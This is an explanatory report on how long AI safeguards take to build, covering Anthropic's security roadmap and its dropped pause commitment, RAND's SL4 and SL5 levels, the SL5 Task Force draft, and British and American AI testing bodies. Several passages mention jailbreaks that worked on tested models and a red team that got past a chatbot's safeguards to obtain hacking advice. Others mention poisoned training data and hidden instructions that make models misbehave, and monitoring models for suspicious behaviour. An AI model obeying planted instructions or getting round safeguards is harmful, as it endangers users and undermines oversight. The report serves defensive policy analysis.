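| Policy | Proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | October 19 | December 15, 2026 | Open |
| Policy | Proposals on the pace of AI development | October 19 | January 15, 2027 | Open |

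Goals marked "By May 5" already had their current target dates in the edition of the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published on May 5. Claude's constitution is a public document about the character and principles the company wants its models to have. It is unrelated to the rules for classifiers.

Seven of the twelve goals are closed. Two of them, both safeguards goals, finished early. The three closed security goals finished on or very near their latest deadlines, but one of those deadlines had moved by four and a half months. The policy goal may also have been finished on time, since July 8 is only the date by which Anthropic considered it complete.

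The alignment goal had the least clear-cut outcome. Anthropic kept the constitution public and current, but tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

There are too few cases to support a firm comparison between security and the rest. The goals also differ in size, and a written report is easier to finish on time than a new kind of network. All three closed security goals concerned research or prototypes, and Anthropic chose the projects itself. The broad hardening is the only goal that aims directly at stronger protection across the company, and it is still open. Its planned duration is at least 422 days, by far the longest on the list.

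One of the prototypes did become a working control. An attacker who can't steal a model might try to alter it after training, for example to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, and in the process began signing all of its internal model traffic. The system has caught one rare and harmless error. The measured time from setting the goal to running a prototype on live traffic was 181 days, but this was for protection against tampering, not theft.

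The extreme-security trial shows how uncertain estimates for slow safeguards can be. In May, after early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside world, were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements may be compatible, because answering customers' requests in isolation should be easier than moving all research there. Either way, the company had a much more concrete plan after five months of work than it had after the early discussions.

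Anthropic also expanded the hardening goal in October without changing its date. It added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying platform, because the company is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on its own hardware. Work on both is slower than introducing a new rule for employees' laptops. The goal requires only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders may find it hard to judge in July 2027 whether the company has met the goal.

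Another of Anthropic's open goals is to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. If it succeeds, it will have a substantial defence against trusted insiders more than 19 months after excluding them from the ASL-3 standard in 2025.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act if a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. It could first try a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It also promised not to train models of equal or greater ability until the security was in place. Anthropic thought the harshest steps would rarely be necessary.

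The promise had an exception, which GovAI traces to the 2023 policy. That policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 revision widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

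Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to pause. The company still commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It thinks more dangerous models will probably need security at about RAND's SL4, but it now includes that level only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

The main argument for the change is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It would also delay its most capable models if all its close competitors could show strong safety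 measures that it couldn't match.

The old rule also gave the company a reason to conclude that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that one had would have triggered very expensive security work or a pause. According to GovAI, this was part of Anthropic's justification for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also emphasised how much effort ASL-3 had taken and argued that the highest levels could not yet be achieved. RAND took the same view of SL5 in 2024.

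GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first mostly critical. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged its reputation. They also argued that a real pause would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, while a published report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies the release would attract much less attention. Finally, they worried that the 11 other companies with similar policies might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

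Their view became more favourable on closer study. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would break. They also valued the new roadmap and the regular Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made firmer promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap.

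One of their criticisms was that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the problem is competition between companies. That criticism is somewhat weaker now, because the company has published a policy framework and promised, by January 15, 2027, either proposals for dealing with the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it has none.

The argument about competition is much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A company that stopped for several years to build defences against foreign intelligence services would probably fall far behind. A delay of a few weeks or months to finish a control against insiders would set it back much less. The old policy could have required either pause, and Version 3 removes both obligations unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

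The ASL-3 programme gives each side some support. Anthropic credits the policy with getting many departments to work together on a public goal, and it had the controls running before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. But if Greenblatt is right, the same deadline led the company to relax the standard. A softer target might avoid the temptation to do that, but it also makes difficult security work easier to postpone, as happened with the extreme-security trial.

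In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where none of its specific promises applies. The company's leaders at the time would then decide whether to wait for a late safeguard or sell a model that is ready.

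## Protecting model weights from states

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover attacks by foreign intelligence services that single out the company. RAND designed security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) to stop them. No AI company is known to have reached SL5, so every published lead time for it is a target or an estimate. Most are between two and five years, but they cover different parts of the work.

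### How RAND built its levels

RAND (2024) started its analysis with the attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The others were six government security specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists.

The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and collected ways to steal model weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that someone had used it. They also kept a few on experts' word, either because several experts knew of secret cases or because most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely. The final list has 38 methods, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and a military takeover of the premises.

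The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each group was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. If a method scored above 1 for a group, RAND added a defence against it to the matching security level. Eight methods scored 1 for every group up to organised criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those methods.

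The scores are informed guesses, and they are least reliable for the most capable attackers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND judged the rough centre of their opinions rather than calculating an average. The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, probably because so much of the evidence about state attacks is secret. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

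### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4 a company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, because a state may know of flaws in them that nobody else has found. It stores the weights on isolated systems and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip handles the data so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

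SL5 requires eight independent security layers. Except when the model is serving customers, its weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody works near them unsupervised. The company must prove mathematically that key hardware components follow their design. It must make critical hardware and software itself or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. The model's response time must be constant so that an attacker can't learn anything from variations in it. RAND compares SL5 to the protection of top-secret US intelligence.

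In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Several of the necessary products did not exist, including a device that would hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing them, much as existing security hardware does with encryption keys. But RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might be infeasible, so the remaining work was mostly product development. More money and staff usually speed up product development more than they speed up solving a scientific problem.

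### The five-year estimate

The often repeated figure of five years goes back to a talk that Jeffrey Ladish, head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave in February 2024. In the written version, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish attributes the figure to RAND's 2023 interim report, a short preview of the full study. He was more cautious than many people who repeat it, saying that *some* of the research and development might take *as long as* five years, but that he didn't know whether this was true and hoped someone would prove it wrong. An automatic summary posted under the talk omits the word "some" and gives five years of research as the possible time to reach SL5.

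The final RAND study is vaguer. Its conclusion says only that some of the efforts SL5 requires "may require years to implement".

Five years is therefore an upper estimate for part of the work. It doesn't include putting up buildings or vetting staff, although these could overlap with the research. The five years would end in 2028 if counted from the interim report.

Ladish also guessed, again with little confidence, that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. If he was even roughly right, companies could take a long time just to decide to adopt it, because a company that paid this much alone would fall behind its competitors.

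### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner founded the task force in March 2025. A year later it published a first draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), after working with about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The draft covers only the parts of SL5 with long lead times. The group wrote it as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

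Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with up to $1 billion, years to spend on one operation, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The defender is typically a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption lets them require a network with no public services, which would be hard to reconcile with how AI companies do business today.

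### Secure buildings

The draft's building rules are based on those for the rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby attacker could use to reconstruct data. The racks that hold the weights need a second shield rated at 100 decibels, which cuts a signal to one ten-billionth of its power.

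Shielding and filtered power are best built into a data centre from the start, as far as possible, and the choice of site also affects security. A company that has just finished an ordinary data centre may therefore have to wait until it builds another to get this level of security.

A company that worries only about theft, not sabotage, can save time by following a smaller set of the building rules. Its own security chief can certify the building, which avoids a government queue, though Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether the weights need a separate building or only a separate room or rack. Less strict requirements on these points would make existing data centres easier to convert.

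Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a different shortcut, which is to build small government-backed pilot facilities before any full-scale construction. These would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, they could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

### Accelerator hardware

AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips that sit in a server next to an ordinary processor, the host. An attacker who takes over the host can often read the accelerator's memory. Under the draft standard, the accelerator itself prevents the host from reading its data. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the host can see them. Each chip also needs a built-in identity, encrypted links to neighbouring chips and protection against physical tampering, and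 it must run only code with an approved signature.

Chipmakers have to design these features into a chip before it is manufactured, and developing them takes years. An AI company can ask for them, but only while the chip is still being designed. Current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the host processor, and commercial security guarantees don't cover physical attacks.

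Even if a chip runs only approved code, an attacker could combine permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, prevents this by having the chip's built-in software check the order of operations. A company could also restrict the chip to large blocks of operations that the company has checked in advance. It wouldn't have to wait for a chipmaker, but the engineering would be harder, and the blocks wouldn't add features the chip lacks, such as tamper protection.

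Outside help could speed up the rest. IFP wants the US government to start sharing anti-tamper technology that it has so far kept to itself. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step and feasible in the near term. Some of the protection may therefore arrive well before the full set. But Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. An AI company that buys its chips has less control over this part of the schedule than over work on its own buildings.

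### Staff vetting

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company also interviews those in the top two levels and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company screens everyone again every 13 to 18 months, with those at the highest level screened most often.

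Vetting staff probably involves harder problems than processing the forms. A private company can consult only the sources the law lets it see, which is probably not enough to catch someone working for a foreign intelligence service, according to the draft. Better vetting may require classified government contracts, information sharing or a new law, all of which take negotiation. State laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. Nobody has yet settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

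Government clearances alone wouldn't solve the problem. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign citizens in positions that would be hard to fill with anyone else. She also thought that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much.

A company can save time by granting provisional access under extra controls while it completes the checks. Congress could also write exceptions into employment law, and IFP cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

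Another way is to reduce the number of people who need vetting at the highest level. Some experts in the RAND study insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND's suggestion would ease this conflict by having most staff work with a model through a restricted interface that never lets them copy its weights.

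Vetting also gives state hackers something new to steal. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel files, which hold information that can be used for blackmail. A company that collects similar forms from its staff will have to protect them too, because a foreign agency could use them to choose which employees to approach.

### Isolated networks

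The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites, but each connection passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The weights stay in separate enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Hardware caps the flow of data out of an enclave, a stricter version of the bandwidth limits in Anthropic's ASL-3 programme. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on an encrypted disk that someone carries out.

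Companies can already buy some of this equipment. Changing how researchers work would probably take longer. They couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would need testing and approval first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since the sites constantly exchange large updates. The draft speculates about sending updates by disk once a day for some kinds of training. A company that couldn't make this work would have to fit all its training into one very large secure building, which would bring back construction delays.

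Keeping most work outside the enclaves would reduce the disruption. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models design experiments inside the enclaves and run them on confined machines elsewhere in the SL5 network. They also suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which saves bandwidth for results that people need. Evidence that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state would reduce the disruption most, because sites could then exchange more data by cable. The authors are asking for such evidence but don't yet have it.

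Experts in the RAND study disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Some said the caps were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate work without stopping theft. The Task Force's version depends on the weights being much larger than all the other data a company needs to send out. If that changes, the company will need another defence.

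The caps, like Anthropic's limits, do little to secure research secrets, which Thiergart considers much harder to protect than weights. RAND found in a 2026 study that some measures to protect algorithmic insights might need government support and years of preparation.

### Supply chains

A state that can't break into a data centre may tamper with equipment before it arrives. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet, whose designs Chinese hackers stole by first breaking into less secure contractors. Under the draft standard, an AI company should keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and write security requirements into contracts all the way down to subcontractors. It should also inspect important components, for example with X-rays, and test a sample of its accelerators before accepting them.

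Supply chains are slow to secure because the company has no direct contract with most of the firms involved, and some parts may have only one or two possible suppliers. Moving production to the United States would take far longer. Thiergart thinks there is no time for that and prefers extra controls that make up for an imperfect supply chain. The US government's existing programme of trusted chip factories is open only to government contractors. IFP suggests that the Department of Commerce map the entire chain and perhaps hold reserves of critical parts, which would let companies expand securely at short notice.

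The draft also treats data as part of the supply chain. A document from the internet could contain hidden instructions, or training examples that make a model misbehave later. The draft therefore requires new data to be kept in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed whatever the software flagged. But nobody knows how to detect such content reliably when a skilled attacker has designed it to go unnoticed. The Task Force has thus added a requirement that depends on solving an open research problem, a kind of requirement that RAND avoided in 2024. Money and early contracts could speed up the hardware work, but no one can predict when researchers will solve the detection problem.

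### An option by 2028 or 2029, and six months to activate it

The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it wants any company that chooses SL5 to have it running within six months. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description from the Institute for Security and Technology, gave the activation target as three to six months.

The first target covers the parts that take longest to prepare. To meet it, suitable buildings, chips, suppliers and a way to vet staff must be ready, even if no company has moved its weights yet. The second target is a six-month activation time, which could cover moving the models, switching researchers to the isolated network and completing the last checks on employees. Six months would be far too short if it had to include construction.

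Nobody has tested the six-month figure, and it may depend on how much computing power the company wants to protect. A small secure site could hold one finished model, but a company that wants to keep training its best models at SL5 needs secure space for a large share of its accelerators. It would have to build a large secure data centre in advance or design its ordinary ones to be convertible. Either way, it would have to spend a great deal before deciding whether to move to SL5.

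The schedule is also tight. Thiergart and colleagues chose automated AI research as the main reason for SL5, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If the option to activate SL5 became available at the end of 2028 and a company used it at once, the protection would be running by mid-2029. The company could avoid a gap in protection only if automated researchers arrived later than OpenAI expects or if it activated SL5 early. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late on the current path.

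### The national sprint and other estimates

Under the proposal published by IFP, the White House would coordinate a national effort over two to three years. The proposal shares the Task Force's aim of making SL5 available without forcing anyone to use it yet, but would give much more of the work to government. The Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure software. Intelligence agencies would watch for foreign operations against AI companies. After the pilot facilities, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run together with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

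The two to three years cover the whole coordinated effort. The proposal gives no separate dates for the feasibility study, the pilots and the large data centres, although work on the data centres can't begin until the pilots have succeeded. Completing all three stages within three years seems optimistic. A working pilot in that time is more plausible, and it would already protect a few models.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said her Task Force aimed to create the option of SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. She thought the main infrastructure work "needs to happen in one to two years" because human-level AI might be less than two years away. That deadline doesn't predict how quickly anyone can build. She also judged that the whole effort was starting about three years late.

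| Source | Period | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, citing RAND's interim report | Up to 5 years | Some of the research and development | Estimate |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | 3 years or less | Creating the option of SL5 | Target |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | 1 to 2 years | The main infrastructure work | Time she thinks is available |
| IFP | 2 to 3 years | A national effort to create the option | Proposal |
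| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | About 2 to 4 years, to 2028 or 2029 | Creating the option of SL5 | Target |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 6 months | Activation after a decision | Target |

The Task Force's dates have moved a little later. Three years from May 2025 would end in May 2028, but the March 2026 draft allows until some time in 2029. The 2029 date is close to five years after the project began, so the old estimate that Ladish hoped someone would disprove doesn't look unreasonable.

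Companies also start from well below SL5. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most of the leading companies were finishing SL2 and getting firmly to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts them at roughly SL3 and describes how outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April through a contractor's access. All three are informal judgements. If they are about right, the industry gained less than one level in two years and has yet to reach SL4 or SL5, the two levels meant to protect against states.

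### Standards for secure data centres

Builders and chipmakers need a standard to work to, so the lack of an agreed one could hold up everything else. Work on a standard sped up in the summer of 2026. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held on July 22 and 23, Thiergart presented the SL5 draft and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented a framework for data-centre security. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force described AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres.

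*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which NIST published on July 27 as the first public draft of SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and looks for threats that the older guidance misses. The access zone, for example, is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it takes in requests and data from outside. In very large centres hardware fails daily or even hourly, which makes it hard to notice the unusual events that might reveal an attack.

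SP 800-239 covers the computing environment and leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, so it covers few of the matters that take longest to settle. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later security guidelines, so builders can't yet use it as a specification. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres. The White House published that plan in July 2025, so the first draft of one part took about a year. Public comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026.

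The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require enough protection against leaked radio signals except at classified sites. The think tank recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven standard, as the Task Force has done. This is probably quicker than writing a new standard, because auditors and suppliers already know the existing one.

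RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, addresses whether a company could still run its models for users at all under SL5, a question that Thiergart raised in 2025 and that the Task Force's draft largely avoids. RAND proposes a purpose-built SL5 data centre that only runs trained models. It splits the system into strictly separated parts, sends data between them through devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and uses communication rules that engineers have mathematically proved correct. This is still a design, but it gives builders something more definite to cost and criticise.

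Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways for the United States to raise security at AI companies: mandatory government standards, conditions for selling to the government, an industry certificate and voluntary cooperation. It rates only the mandatory standards as capable of defending against states. Those standards would also burden companies the most, and would require a new law and a new government institute. If this assessment is right, the lead time for SL5 should include the time it takes to pass a law, which none of the estimates in the table includes.

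### Disagreement about whether SL5 is necessary or possible

The experts in the RAND study disagreed about the security measures as well as the schedule. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed fundamentally, with views ranging from the belief that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including the most capable states, to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The most disputed measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

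Spending years building SL5 makes little sense if SL3 is enough to protect weights from states, or if no level of security is. In the first case, the leading companies may be nearly finished. In the second, the money would do more good elsewhere.

The historical record is strong evidence against the first view. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Some of them were surely better protected than a typical AI company at SL3.

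The record is less conclusive about the second view, because successful defences rarely make the news and a list of famous breaches therefore can't show that defence is hopeless. Ladish takes a middle position. He thinks advanced states can break into almost any target, but the expense forces them to choose among targets. If he is right, SL5 could be worth building even if it only made theft slower and more expensive. Delay has some value of its own, because stolen weights are worth less once better models exist.

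But cost may deter states less than one would expect because, as RAND points out, a state can reuse hacking tools for much less than it paid to develop them. States are also least inclined to economise on their top targets, which are likely to include AI companies. RAND claims only that SL5 could plausibly work, which seems about as strong a claim as anyone can defend until a working example exists.

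A data centre designed to meet SL5 would need a serious test. IFP proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real employees. Ordinary security firms can't imitate such operations. If a data centre withstood several of these attacks, that would be the best available evidence that it had reached SL5, though a foreign agency might still know a method the Americans don't. If it failed, it would need repairs, possibly to a finished building or an installed chip, and then another test. None of the published schedules includes time for this.

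## Public bodies that test AI models

A government that wants to check an AI company's safety claims needs people who can test models and access to the models. The United Kingdom founded a testing body within months, and the body was publishing results after about a year, but more than three years on it still relied on companies' cooperation. The United States founded its own body almost as quickly. But when the US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, it used an older law and gave its testers little say in the decision.

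### Britain's AI Security Institute

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a May 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government had already announced an AI taskforce with £100 million on April 24, so the time taken to set up the institute should be counted from that date.

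Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, later reported that the responsible department had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI when he started. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on November 2, 2023, 192 days after the first announcement.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, and on May 20 it published its first results, 392 days after the taskforce was announced. It had tested five leading models, which it did not name. Basic jailbreaks worked on all five. Several models could solve simple hacking exercises but struggled with harder ones. The public could already use these models, and testing such models is easier to arrange than testing a model before release. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024,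 about 14 months after the taskforce began.

In 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the new remit centred on national security and dropped subjects such as bias and freedom of speech. The institute then had to recruit experts on criminal uses of AI, so even an established body needs some time to prepare for a new danger.

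The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. The New York Times reports a total workforce of roughly 100, which may be an older or looser count. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. It has measured how models from Anthropic and OpenAI perform in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

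Those six days are an activation time, like the short time it took to repair Anthropic's classifiers. They depended on three years of recruitment and the companies' trust. Government pay makes recruitment harder. Staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

### The American counterpart

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, on November 1, 2023. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together with the British institute.

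| Step | United Kingdom | Days from start | United States | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government announces the body | April 24, 2023 | 0 | November 1, 2023 | 0 |
| Permanent institute | November 2, 2023 | 192 | November 1, 2023 | 0 |
| Early access to unreleased models | June 20, 2024 (release of a model it had tested) | 423 | August 29, 2024 (agreements) | 302 |
| Results of the joint test | November 19, 2024 | 575 | November 19, 2024 | 384 |
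| Legal power to demand a model | None by mid-2026 | – | None by mid-2026 | – |

The American institute reached the joint test about six months faster, but it had an existing agency to house it and a British partner that had already worked out some of the methods. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence of which government was better organised.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $5 million is half of a two-year loan. The British institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. Its funding would therefore be about $90 million a year, so the £360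 million (about $480 million) usually quoted for it probably covers several years.

The American body has struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after being appointed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent leader by November, and the staff's new reporting lines had raised doubts about its independence.

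It has also become harder to judge the centre's work. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to allow publication of the research where possible. The ban isn't total, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June. In November the centre also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps its users.

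### Expertise, access and legal authority

The expertise took only somewhat longer to build than the organisation, because both governments could hire people who already knew how to test models. Keeping those people is harder. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the best in Washington, yet the documents accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may report its findings privately.

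More money would help CAISI, but Congress moves slowly even when the parties agree. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that its sponsors have not introduced, would authorise $100 million for the centre. A House spending ceiling limits a narrower bill to $20 million. According to FedScoop, one sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. IFP considers $15 million too little for the duties the administration has already given the centre.

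Access to models depends on the companies that develop them. The American centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, about two and a half years after its founding. All of its agreements are voluntary. The British institute can't compel companies to give it access either, and they don't tell it how they trained their best models. Testers who work well with a company can get results in days, but the company can end the arrangement just as quickly.

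A voluntary body cannot keep a model off the market, even if it finds a dangerous flaw. Only a government with legal authority can do that, and the EU has chosen to write such powers into law, which takes longer. The British institute partly makes up for its lack of authority through influence. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it works closely with the national cybersecurity agency. CAISI had less influence when its government had to decide quickly about a model.

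### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under one clause, these provisions cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

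Under the order, the lead agencies only consult NIST, along with other bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relied on existing budgets and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work, and with what resources. The order could move quickly partly because the NSA and other agencies already existed, but it could not create new evaluators in 60 days.

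The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, on or slightly after the August 1 deadline, so about 60 days is a fair estimate of how long it took to write. It has not published the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that outsiders still didn't know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore can't tell when, or whether, the framework began to work as a safeguard.

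### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department acted before the framework was in place. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the department barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users within hours.

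*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the department could act so fast. An agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a draft and takes public comments. Under the export rules, the department can instead send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government hasn't published its legal basis for the Anthropic letter, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on these rules, which are based on a 2018 law.

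The government acted three days after the release of Fable 5, using a 2018 law that Congress had not designed for AI models. Counting from the passage of that law, the preparation took nearly eight years. The response shows how fast officials can use an existing power, but not how long it would take to put a purpose-built one in place.

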